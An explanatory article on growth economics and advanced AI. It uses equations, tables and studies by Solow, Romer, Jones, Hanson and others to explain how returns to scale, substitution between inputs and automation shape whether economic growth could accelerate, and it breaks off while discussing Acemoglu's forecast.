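# Diminishing returns as a guard against runaway growth in economic models of advanced AI

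## Returns to inputs and the shapes of growth

Growth economics studies why an economy's output rises over time and how fast it can keep rising. Its standard tool is a small set of equations in which machines, workers and technology produce output, and part of that output pays for more machines. This creates a feedback loop, because the new machines produce more output. Advanced AI adds further loops to the equations, because AI can do the work of people, including the research that improves AI.

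Modellers usually limit such loops by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of an input adds less output than the one before if the other inputs stay fixed. On a farm with two drivers, for example, a tenth tractor adds very little. Under this assumption, the loop from machines to output and back weakens as machines accumulate, whereas growth can otherwise speed up without limit. But economists use "returns" in several ways, and whether growth speeds up depends on which inputs a modeller counts together.

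### The production function

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The version that appears most often in this literature is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, the value of the goods and services the economy produces in a year. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. L is labour, counted in workers or hours. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and 1% more capital raises output by about α%. If every input is paid what its last unit adds to output, as it would be in a competitive market, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, put that share at about one third in developed countries.

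A is total factor productivity, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as a comparison of the quantity of goods and services produced to the inputs used. If two countries have the same machines and workforce but one produces twice as much, its A is twice as high. Better designs, methods and management all raise A, which growth economists often call technology.

### Returns to one input, to all inputs and to accumulable inputs

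In an example where α is one third, one unit of machines and one unit of workers make one unit of output. With the same workforce and technology, making 2 units of output takes 8 units of machines, making 3 takes 27, and making 4 takes 64. This pattern is called diminishing returns to a single input. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains the intuition that all the workers are eventually fully occupied with the machines they already run.

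Doubling the workers along with the machines exactly doubles output, because the two exponents sum to 1. Economists call this constant returns to scale. They usually defend it with a replication argument, which holds that a second copy of every factory, staffed with a second set of workers, should make as much as the original. The argument requires that everything that matters be copied. Robert Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, acknowledged that assuming constant returns to capital and labour amounts to assuming there is no scarce resource, such as land, that nobody can increase.

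If land is added back as a fixed input, doubling machines and workers less than doubles output, which is a case of decreasing returns to scale. The effect may be small. The 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* puts the income share of natural resources below 5%. If the exponents on machines and workers sum to 0.95, doubling both multiplies output by about 1.93. Decreasing returns to scale is a stronger condition than diminishing returns to each input. The plain Cobb–Douglas function has diminishing returns to both machines and workers but constant returns to scale.

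Whether growth accelerates depends on the returns to the accumulable inputs alone, which neither property settles. Accumulable inputs are those whose stock grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable because output can be spent on more of them. Land is not, and neither is human labour, at least in rich countries today, where higher output no longer leads to larger families. In a Cobb–Douglas function, these returns are measured by *d*, the sum of the exponents on the accumulable inputs. If *d* is above 1, doubling all the accumulable inputs more than doubles output.

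With machines as the only accumulable input, *d* is one third. If firms could also build their workers, the exponent on labour would join the sum and *d* would be 1. Technology can push it higher still, because ideas are non-rival: one factory's use of a solar panel design does not stop another factory from using it. Nobody has to invent the design twice in order to run twice as many factories, so an improvement in technology comes on top of the doubling that replication already gives. (How much research a given improvement takes is a separate matter, and models of research add parameters for duplicated effort and for ideas that get harder to find.)

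The exponents can sum to more than 1 even when every input on the list has diminishing returns. Suppose that output depends on machines and technology, that investment can increase both, and that each has an exponent of 0.6. Doubling either one alone raises output by 52%, while doubling both raises it by 130%.

### The feedback equation

To see what these sums do to growth over time, it helps to shrink the whole economy to one quantity and one loop:

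dy/dt = k·y^p

In the equation dy/dt = k·y^p, y is the quantity that grows, dy/dt is its gain per year, k is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current level of y affects further gains. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, k·y^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as y rises. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, so y grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with y.

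Every case starts with y = 1 and k = 0.02, so y initially grows at 2% a year. The table gives the level of y, with the growth rate at that moment in brackets.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 2.25 (1.3%) | 2.7 (2%) | 4 (4%) |
| 90 | 3.6 (1.1%) | 6.0 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| 100 | 4 (1%) | 7.4 (2%) | infinite |

The value in the last cell is infinite because each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With p = 1.5, y first doubles after about 29 years, then after about 21 more, then after about 15 more. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one. For any p above 1 and a start at y = 1, that time is 1/((p−1)·k) years, which here comes to 100.

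The sum *d* determines the exponent p. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive this relationship in *Explosive growth from AI automation* for an economy that invests a fixed fraction of its output in accumulable inputs and keeps those inputs in constant proportions. Here x is the whole bundle of those inputs, and wear and tear is ignored.

1. Output is proportional to x^d, so output gains x^(d−1) for each unit added to the bundle, up to a constant.
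2. The bundle grows by an amount proportional to output, so dY/dt is proportional to x^(d−1)·Y.
3. Since x is proportional to Y^(1/d), the term x^(d−1) equals Y^(1−1/d), again up to a constant.
4. Multiplying the two gives dY/dt proportional to Y^(2−1/d).

So p = 2 − 1/*d*, and p is above 1 exactly when *d* is. The columns of the table correspond to *d* = 2/3, *d* = 1 and *d* = 2. If only machines accumulate and *d* is 1/3, then p = −1. Starting from the same 2% growth rate, that economy reaches 2.2 times its initial output after a century, and wear and tear would slow it further. The economy with two exponents of 0.6 has *d* = 1.2 and p of about 1.17, and its equation gives infinite output in year 300.

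The long-run path of growth changes abruptly at p = 1. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of runaway growth follow trivially from this knife-edge, because output returns to ordinary finite growth if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1 and races to infinity if it is slightly above. That is correct about the very long run, but small differences in p matter much less over a century. With p = 0.95, 1 and 1.05, the equation above gives 6.7, 7.4 and 8.2 after 100 years, and output with p = 1.05 does not reach infinity until year 1,000. The farther p is from 1, the sooner the difference becomes noticeable.

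### Super-exponential, singular, explosive

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also requires the rate to eventually exceed every fixed level, so a rise from 2% towards a ceiling of 3% would not count. A path has a finite-time singularity if it reaches infinity at a finite date in the equations, as the path with p = 1.5 does. In the equation dy/dt = k·y^p, every super-exponential path has a singularity, but other equations allow super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date.

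Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) named the two outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and many later authors use their labels. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates increase without bound but stay finite at any moment, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects infinite output; the usual view is that such an equation might describe a period of real history well but stop fitting before the date of the singularity.

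"Explosive growth" is a looser phrase, and authors use it in two senses. One is a speed. Davidson means growth of gross world product, the output of the whole world, by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent pace. Erdil and Besiroglu keep the same figure and add a safeguard: output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. The other sense is a shape, namely super-exponential growth. It is the one at work when Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, make growth explosive if the combined feedback loops overcome diminishing returns, a condition that mentions no annual rate. (Tom Davidson is an author of both works, so the name on the cover is no guide to the meaning.)

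An economy can be explosive in one sense for a long time without being explosive in the other. An economy that grew at a constant 35% a year would be explosive by speed but exponential in shape. The economy with p = 1.5 is super-exponential from its first day, yet it grows by only 4% at year 50 and does not pass 30% until about year 93.

### Elasticity of substitution

Adding up exponents works because the Cobb–Douglas function assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If ovens become 1% cheaper relative to bakers, a bakery that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of ovens to bakers by about σ%. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like the left and right shoes in Trammell and Korinek's example. If σ is infinite, either input can replace the other without limit.

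Suppose the bakery starts with one oven and one baker, which matter equally and together make one batch an hour. The owner then buys 99 more ovens and hires nobody.

| Elasticity of substitution | Batches an hour with 100 ovens and one baker |
|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.98 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 |
| σ infinite | 50.5 |

At σ = 0.5, the bakery could never make more than two batches, however many ovens it added, because the baker would be a bottleneck. Whenever σ is below 1, plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other, and returns to the plentiful input fall much faster than in the Cobb–Douglas case. At σ = 0.5, going from one oven to two raises output by a third, while going from 100 to 200 raises it by half a percent. At σ = 1, every doubling of the ovens raises output by 41%.

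Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that are well below 1. A Cobb–Douglas function assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so it probably overstates how much adding more of today's machines could raise output without more people to work with them. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about whether AI would raise this elasticity, and for how many kinds of work.

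### Machine intelligence as an input

In these models, machine intelligence means the cognitive work that AI supplies. Modellers often measure it as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, as Ord describes in discussing recent work on AI research. If a data centre can run 1,000 AI workers, doubling its chips would let it run 2,000, and so would software that needs half the computation for each task. Both changes together would let it run 4,000.

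Measured this way, machine intelligence can replace labour in the production function while accumulating like capital, since output can be spent on chips and on research that improves software. But the measure counts only how much work AI can do at a given level of ability, and Ord points out that a model built on it describes an explosion of labour or efficiency, not strictly of intelligence. Ord therefore treats the results as something of a lower bound, because AI could also direct its research effort towards becoming more capable.

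## Why growth models assume diminishing returns

Growth accelerates when *d*, the sum of the exponents on the accumulable inputs, is above 1. Standard growth models prevent this with assumptions in up to four places.

| Place in the equations | Usual assumption | Loop that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on capital (α) | Below 1, often about one third | Output buys machines, which make more output |
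| Labour (L) | Grows at a rate that output does not affect | Output supports more people, who make more output |
| Land and other natural resources | Fixed in quantity | All of them, because every other input must share the same land |
| Fishing-out parameter (β) | Above 0 | Better technology helps research, which improves technology |

The fishing-out parameter, β, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, a constant research effort improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as technology improves.

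Modellers give four reasons for these choices. Growth in rich countries has been steady, the equations are hard to work with unless a steady path exists, copying a factory shows how physical inputs scale, and the physical world is finite. These reasons do not all support the same rows of the table, and some are much stronger than others.

### Solow and the exponent on capital

Before 1956, the leading model of growth came from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who assumed that a unit of output always takes the same amounts of capital and labour. As long as workers are available, growth in such an economy equals the saving rate divided by the capital needed per unit of output. If each unit of output needs four units of capital, saving 8% of output gives 2% growth and saving 16% gives 4%. Writers on poor countries concluded that a sustained rise in saving would move a country from slow growth to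 fast growth. In his Nobel lecture, Solow (1987) recalled finding this conclusion implausible but could no longer remember exactly why.

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, Solow kept the other assumptions of the Harrod–Domar model but let firms substitute capital for labour. Capital grows at a yearly rate of s·Y/K, where s is the share of output saved, Y is output and K is capital. Suppose that s is 10%, the workforce grows by 2% a year, and α, the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%, is one third. Capital grows faster than the workforce while it is worth less than five years of output. But each added machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so Y/K falls and capital growth slows to 2%. If people then double their saving to 20%, output per worker eventually rises by 41%, and growth returns to 2%.

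In this model, only better technology, not saving, can keep income per person growing. Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate.

Solow gave reasons for two of the assumptions in the table. He left out scarce land, and so assumed constant returns to capital and labour together, because this seemed "the natural assumption to make in a theory of growth". He kept labour out of the feedback loop to limit the scope of the article, saying that letting the population respond to output, with land fixed, "would take us too far afield". He did not argue that population never responds to output.

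Diminishing returns to capital also do not guarantee that growth from saving dies out. Solow's own counterexample is the production function Y = (a√K + √L)², in which capital and labour replace each other more easily than in the Cobb–Douglas function. Each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, but never less than a². With a = 0.5 and a saving rate of 10%, capital always grows by more than 2.5% a year. If the workforce grows at 2%, output per worker therefore rises forever without any new technology. *Long-Run Growth Theories and Empirics* gives the general condition that growth can continue without technical progress if the return to an accumulable input stays above some positive floor, however much of it the economy accumulates. Growth stops in the Cobb–Douglas case because the return to capital falls all the way to zero, which is a stronger property than diminishing returns.

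### Copying factories and reusing ideas

According to the replication argument, a second identical factory with identical staff doubles output. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, applies this argument to a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. With a second factory and another 100 workers, the firm makes 200,000 drives a year without redesigning the drive. If it had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have made 30-megabyte drives in the same factories. Doubling everything, including the design work, therefore triples the storage it produces.

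The replication argument supports constant returns to physical inputs taken together, and increasing returns once ideas count as an input. It supports diminishing returns to machines only when the number of workers stays fixed. It therefore provides half of the case for accelerating growth, and is a weak guard against it if machines can do the workers' jobs.

In Romer's model, the number of new designs is proportional to both the skilled labour in research and the stock of existing designs. A fixed group of researchers then improves technology by a constant percentage every year, which is the case of β = 0. Romer acknowledged that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". The proportional form was convenient to analyse, and Romer saw "no evidence from recent history" that opportunities for research were diminishing. Romer also fixed the total supply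 of skilled labour, largely because constant growth rates make the analysis much simpler.

In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology, and if the number keeps rising, so does the growth rate. This strong implication is easy to miss because the model holds the supply of researchers fixed.

### More researchers, the same growth

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) showed that the history of industrialized countries contradicts this implication. A later survey, *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), gives the figures. Income per person in the United States has stayed close to a trend of 1.8% annual growth since 1870. A forecast extending the 1870–1929 trend would have come close to the income level of the early 2000s. Meanwhile, the number of research scientists and engineers in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United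 States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993.

With β = 0, eight times as many researchers should have raised growth from 2% to about 16%. Even if researchers duplicated so much of one another's work that it took four times as many people to get twice the results, growth should still have almost tripled. But US growth averaged 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, against 1.75% from 1870 to 1929.

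Jones changed Romer's model so that each further percentage improvement in technology takes more research than the last. In the resulting semi-endogenous growth model, ideas drive growth, but steady growth needs ever more researchers. The long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows, and a permanent research subsidy raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

Schooling offers a similar test. In a model by Robert Lucas (1988), growth is proportional to the effort people put into acquiring skills. Americans spent far more years in education over the twentieth century, but growth did not rise to match. The model could still hold only if on-the-job training fell by enough to offset the extra schooling, and Jones finds little evidence that it did.

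This is the best of the four reasons because it rests on observed growth, but why that growth was steady remains uncertain. In a rival group of models, a larger economy has more products, and research on one product does not help the others. Extra researchers spread across the extra products, so growth does not accelerate even though research on each product has β = 0. *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory* finds support for this account in US data for 1964–2001, when total employment and research staff grew but average employment per product line did not depend on the size of the economy. Jones objects that this account requires the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to the population, because growth would accelerate if the number of products grew more slowly.

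Steady growth may also have come from forces that cannot last. Jones attributes about 80% of post-war US growth to rising education and a rising share of workers in research, and only about 20% to growth in the population that produces ideas. The share of workers in research cannot pass 100%. By this accounting, growth stayed steady because temporary boosts happened to follow one another smoothly, and it could slow when they end.

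Steady growth is therefore good evidence that adding researchers did not speed up growth while people were doing the research, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, cites 150 years of growth at roughly 2% and still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence would accelerate growth.

### Steady paths and finite welfare

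Part of the case for diminishing returns is mathematical. Economists like to study a balanced growth path, on which every variable grows at a constant rate that could continue forever. Such a path is easy to solve for and compare with data. If returns to the accumulable inputs are too strong, no such path exists.

The restriction on β in Jones's semi-endogenous model is an example. When the number of researchers grows steadily, β above 0 gives a balanced growth path. If β were 0, the growth rate would keep rising and no such path would exist. Davidson and colleagues also use a semi-endogenous model, with research in several sectors, and ask when automation can offset diminishing returns to ideas. That question would matter little if returns did not diminish. If a modeller restricts β only to obtain a steady path, steady growth in the results is not evidence that explosive growth is impossible.

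Growth can continue forever at a constant rate only if some quantity in the model increases each year in exact proportion to its size (p = 1 in the feedback equation). In Romer's model, that quantity is technology. With a fixed number of researchers, growth fades if β is slightly above 0 and explodes if β is slightly below it. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) objected for the same reason to newer theories that relied on exactly constant returns to capital, calling this "a very nonrobust assumption".

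Jones replies that every model of sustained exponential growth needs an exact value somewhere. Solow's 1956 model has one because it assumes, without explanation, that technology grows at a constant percentage rate. Models can therefore be compared by how believable their exact value is. For capital, the exponent would have to be 1, but capital's share of income suggests about one third. For ideas, Jones sees little intuition or evidence in favour of β = 0. Population is the least objectionable place for an exact value, because twice as many people with the same family habits will have twice as many babies.

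That is a reasonable defence of semi-endogenous models, but it makes steady growth depend on a steadily growing population. Davidson notes that the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, in which case these models imply slower growth in income per person. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that growing populations are the ultimate explanation for the steady growth so far, so the theory that best explains this growth gives little reason to expect it to continue at the same rate.

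Some economists have tried to do without an exact value. Davidson describes a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto in which research has increasing returns, but profits attract new firms just fast enough to spread research thinner and hold growth steady. Oddly, the model implies that the number of firms must grow faster than the population, and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity in finite time.

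The exact-value objection is also relevant to the Foundation for American Innovation's complaint that forecasts of runaway growth depend on a knife-edge. That complaint applies more strongly to endless steady growth, which needs p to equal exactly 1, than to runaway growth, which only needs p to be above 1.

Welfare imposes a separate mathematical condition. People in these models often choose how much to save by comparing the total welfare that different plans would give over an endless future. If several plans all give infinite welfare, there is no way to rank them. Jones therefore adds a condition that keeps the total finite, which amounts to

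ρ > n + (1 − ζ)·g

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount future welfare, n is population growth, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ζ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If n = 1%, g = 2% and ζ = 0.5, the discount rate must exceed 2%. If g were 10%, it would have to exceed 6%, and if g rose without limit, no fixed discount rate would be high enough.

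When ζ is above 1, however, welfare per person approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Total discounted welfare is then finite as long as the discount rate exceeds population growth, no matter how fast consumption grows. So the need for finite welfare is a reason to limit growth in a model only under some assumptions about what people value. It is also not evidence about how productive the next machine or researcher will be.

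### Finite materials

The usual reason for including a fixed factor in the production function is that the planet has a fixed amount of land and a limited stock of minerals. Solow thought the theory didn't need one as long as people could clear new farmland at roughly constant cost.

Ideas complicate the argument, because they let people get more value from the same materials. Jones's example is silicon dioxide, which for thousands of years was useful mainly as sand and is now the raw material for computer chips. Materials can also be arranged in an enormous number of ways. Just twenty objects can be put in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. Most of those arrangements may be worthless, though, as the economist George Akerlof is said to have suggested when he asked how many of the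 combinations in a similar calculation were like chicken ice cream.

Because materials are finite, output probably cannot grow forever, and physical limits are a strong reason to reject forecasts of infinite output. But we can infer little from those limits about the path growth will take. Growth could accelerate for decades and then stop, or it could slow long before any physical limit mattered. Some models of the distant past include a fixed factor of production and still produce accelerating growth.

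### When population grew with output

The main objection to the usual assumptions is that economists fitted them to an unusual period. Over the last 150 years, richer countries have had smaller families, so labour has not accumulated as output grew. For most of history, labour did accumulate, because more food let more children survive, and the larger population produced more food and more ideas.

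Jones illustrates the process with a hypothetical small ancient population that takes 1,000 years to find a new idea. The idea raises income, families grow, and the fixed supply of land eventually drives income back to subsistence. But the population is now larger, so the next idea takes only 800 years, and the one after that takes even less. Ronald Lee (1988) and Michael Kremer (1993) built models of this kind, in which growth speeds up.

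Growth can accelerate in this way even when land, labour and research all have diminishing returns. Suppose β is 1, so that doubling the level of technology halves the percentage improvement from a given research effort. Suppose also that land has an exponent of one third, income stays at subsistence, and research effort rises in proportion to population. Each doubling of technology then lets the same land support eight times as many people. With eight times as many researchers, each half as effective, technology grows four times as fast as before. If the population had stayed fixed, growth would have halved. The returns to land, labour and research are the same in both cases, but growth accelerates in the first because labour responds to output.

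Estimates of world output roughly fit the accelerating case. Davidson reports the series that David Roodman (2020) used, in which annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Roodman found that a simple curve with a finite-time singularity fits these data well. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinite output in 2047. A version that allows for random shocks gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%.

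That forecast leaves out the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. Davidson dates it to about 1880 in developed countries. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population, and so no longer produced more ideas by that route. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating shortly afterwards. Roodman's model, which doesn't include this change, implies faster world growth since 1960 than occurred. A 2001 model by Jones includes a β above 0 and a fall in birth rates, and it reproduces both the long acceleration and the levelling off in the twentieth century.

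This history calls for caution, partly because nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Jones's chart of income per person over 12,000 years assumes zero growth before 1500, following the economic historian Angus Maddison and others. Davidson calls the ancient figures highly uncertain, and adds that models combining the long acceleration with the demographic transition are fairly complex and were designed with these patterns in mind. Their good fit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

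Many economic historians, and most papers on growth over the very long run, emphasize a single break around the industrial revolution, with no steady acceleration before or after it. Growth at that time was faster than Roodman's model implies, which favours this view. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed that growth rose in one slow transition between 1500 and 1900.

Kremer offered evidence for the role of population that does not depend on estimates of ancient output. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated five regions: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by initial population. Eurasia and Africa had ocean-going ships, Australia had boomerangs and sophisticated stone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no effect, the chance of the two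 rankings matching would be 1 in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the ranking.

Davidson concludes that the loop through population probably played an important role but was not the only cause. The step-change view would weaken the case for another acceleration, but its defenders would still have to explain why growth jumped in the past and could not jump again. If the loop through population did drive the earlier acceleration, it ended when birth rates fell and higher output no longer led to more workers. Advanced AI could make labour grow with output again, because an economy can spend its output on machines that do the work of people.

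## Automated production: growth, wages and saving

Suppose machines can do people's work in making goods, while technology otherwise stays the same. Output can then buy more machines, which produce more output. How much growth this loop can produce depends on the combined exponent on all the inputs that output can buy.

### The capital loop

Imagine an economy that saves 20% of its output and spends it on machines, while 5% of its machines wear out each year. If K is the stock of machines and output is K^a, the stock changes each year by

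K' = 0.2·K^a − 0.05·K

The stock starts at K = 1, so it initially grows by 15% a year whatever the value of a.

| Exponent a | K in year 20 | K in year 50 | K in year 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 9.5 | Stops near 10 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 162 | 2,430 | Stops near 1 million |
| 1 | 20 | 1,800 | 3.3 million | Grows 15% a year forever |
| 1.1 | 44 | 200 million | – | Infinite after about 57 years |

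Growth stops when all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines. With a = 0.4, a stock of 10 machines makes about 2.5 units of output, and saving a fifth of that is just enough to replace the 5% of machines that wear out.

With a = 0.9, the same thing happens at a stock about 100,000 times larger, and the economy takes nearly 500 years to get halfway there. Its stock of machines still grows by 7% a year after 50 years and by 4% after a century. Mild diminishing returns therefore limit growth but allow many decades of growth far faster than any rich country has today.

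### When machines replace workers

Today a is about one third, because machines need people to work with them. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek start from the opposite extreme, in which machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = A·K + B·L

Here B is what a worker produces, and A is how many machines a machine can build in a year. An extra machine adds A to output however many machines there already are, so returns to machines no longer diminish. If A is 0.5, the saving rate is 20% and 5% of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year forever. Doubling the saving rate triples that growth to 15%, whereas in Solow's model it left long-run growth unchanged.

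Steady technical progress, which produces steady growth in Solow's model, makes growth speed up in the automated economy. As A rises, each generation of machines copies itself faster than the last.

An economy can reach this point without machines becoming dramatically cheaper. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that can invest in either equipment for workers or robots that replace them. As equipment accumulates, labour becomes scarcer and wages rise, until a robot is a better investment than more equipment. If equipment earns one third of income, that happens once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. So if robots that can do all work are possible at any fixed price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

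Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast such an economy could grow at 2023 hardware prices. They assume no technical progress and constant returns to capital and workers together, where the workers can be people or AI systems. With the capital stock and labour force of the United States, output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker < $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output saved. They take a best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and assume that AI software could do the same work with the same amount of computation. An AI worker then costs about $15,000 in chips and electricity, and a saving rate of 20% is enough. Western countries have saved that much in the past.

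The result depends heavily on the cost estimate. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, which is towards the high end of the estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu price an industrial robot at about $100,000, and adding one for every AI worker would raise the required saving rate to about 83%. But they expected hardware prices to halve roughly every two and a half years, which would soon make up for a tenfold error. They consider the calculation evidence that explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year, does not require increasing returns, though they do not strongly endorse it.

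### Land and other fixed factors

Machines and AI workers still need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land for brevity, and give it an exponent of 0.05, since natural resources earn less than 5% of income. That leaves an exponent of 0.95 on everything that output can buy. With that exponent, growth in the capital loop above would stop only when the stock reached about a trillion times its initial level.

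If technology is fixed, growth must still end eventually. If technology improves at a steady rate, land keeps growth from accelerating, so growth is steady, but much faster than today's. When 95% of income goes to machines, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which buys 1% more machines, which raise output by another 0.95%, and so on, for a total gain of 20%. When only a third of income goes to machines, the total gain is 1.5%.

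| | Machines need workers (a = 1/3) | Machines replace workers, no fixed factor | Machines replace workers, land has a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with fixed technology | Stops | Continues at a constant rate | Stops after a very long time |
| Doubling the saving rate | Raises output by 41% | Raises the growth rate permanently | Raises output about 500,000-fold in the end |
| Technology improves 1% a year | Output grows 1.5% a year | Growth keeps accelerating | Output grows 20% a year |
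| Labour's share of income | About two thirds | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson assumed much stronger diminishing returns and still found very fast growth. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he gives labour an exponent of 0.25, computers 0.02 and all other capital, including education, 0.5. These sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. He says he made this assumption "to avoid super-exponential growth". He also assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

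Before machines can replace workers, this economy grows by 4.3% a year. Afterwards, it grows by 45% and doubles every 18 months. Two things change:

- **The loop gets stronger.** Labour becomes something that output can buy, so the exponent on accumulable inputs rises from 0.52 to 0.77. Each 1% of outside progress now adds 4.3% to output in the end, up from 2.1%.
- **Cheaper computers matter more.** Falling computer prices used to affect an input with an exponent of 0.02. They now affect machine labour as well, which brings the exponent to 0.27.

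Most of the jump comes from the assumption that computer prices keep falling. If they stopped, Hanson's equation would give growth of only 4.3% after automation, because a sum of 0.77 is too low for the loop to sustain growth without outside progress. In this model, automation therefore multiplies technical progress that is already under way, and a large jump in growth requires that progress to be very fast.

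Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that more production leads to better methods and cheaper computers. With an exponent of 0.25 on human labour, the economy doubles every 16 years. If machines take over enough work to lower that exponent to 0.241, it doubles every 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the economy grows ever faster. This suggests that feedbacks that are mild individually can together be very close to the point where growth starts to accelerate.

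All these models assume that an economy can partly make up for scarce land with more machines. If the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is below 1, land eventually becomes a bottleneck, its share of income rises towards 100%, and growth stops however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek think such a constraint is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. They note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and that rare-earth metals are common in low concentrations throughout the crust.

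Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious about energy and estimate room for a thousandfold increase. Land is more limited, since cities and other built-up areas already cover about 1.5% of the habitable surface. Even if output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, there would be room for roughly a hundredfold increase. An economy growing by 30% a year would use that up in less than 18 years. Such limits would therefore allow explosive growth only for a short period.

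### The objection about constant returns

The Foundation for American Innovation applies its knife-edge objection to the assumption of constant returns to capital, which economists usually treat as a toy case. In its essay, the foundation predicts that AI will spread through the economy in waves, each speeding up growth and then leveling off. Growth would rise for a time, possibly by a lot, and then settle down, leaving income at a higher level. The foundation finds sustained growth of 30% a year very hard to imagine.

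Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for AI workers assumes constant returns but does not require them to be exactly constant. Suppose that machines and AI workers initially grow by 30% a year, that their exponents sum to 0.9 instead of 1, and that wear and tear is negligible. After their numbers have risen a hundredfold, they still grow by about 19% a year. Exponents that sum to 0.9 produce the temporary acceleration that the essay predicts, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast growth would get and how long it would last.

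Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth can accelerate without constant returns if better technology feeds back into growth. Using an estimate of how quickly research gets harder in the United States, they find that an exponent of about 0.68 on accumulable inputs would be enough. The essay replies that this estimate would not hold with a very large number of AI researchers, and that the return on research would fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. Assumptions about factories cannot settle this disagreement about research.

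The essay's example for production is weaker because it involves diminishing returns to only one input. The essay says that migrant workers in Qatar produce little at the margin because their supply is practically unlimited. In an automated economy, by contrast, tools and buildings multiply along with the AI workers.

The speed of investment is a better reason for doubt. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% would be only double a rate that has already occurred. The Foundation's essay argues that China was catching up from a low base, and that existing institutions could not cope with such growth in a rich economy. The leading economies cannot copy factories and methods from elsewhere, as a country that is catching up can. China's growth shows that physical capital can accumulate quickly, but not that a rich country could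 reorganize itself at twice that pace.

### Forecasts of a one-time gain

Other economists expect AI to produce a single, modest rise in productivity. In a 2024 model, Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated the gain by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over or improve within a decade by the percentage it will save on their cost. If AI saved 15% on tasks that make up 4% of the economy, for example, productivity would rise once, by 0.6%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu expects total factor productivity to rise by roughly 0.55% over the next ten years.

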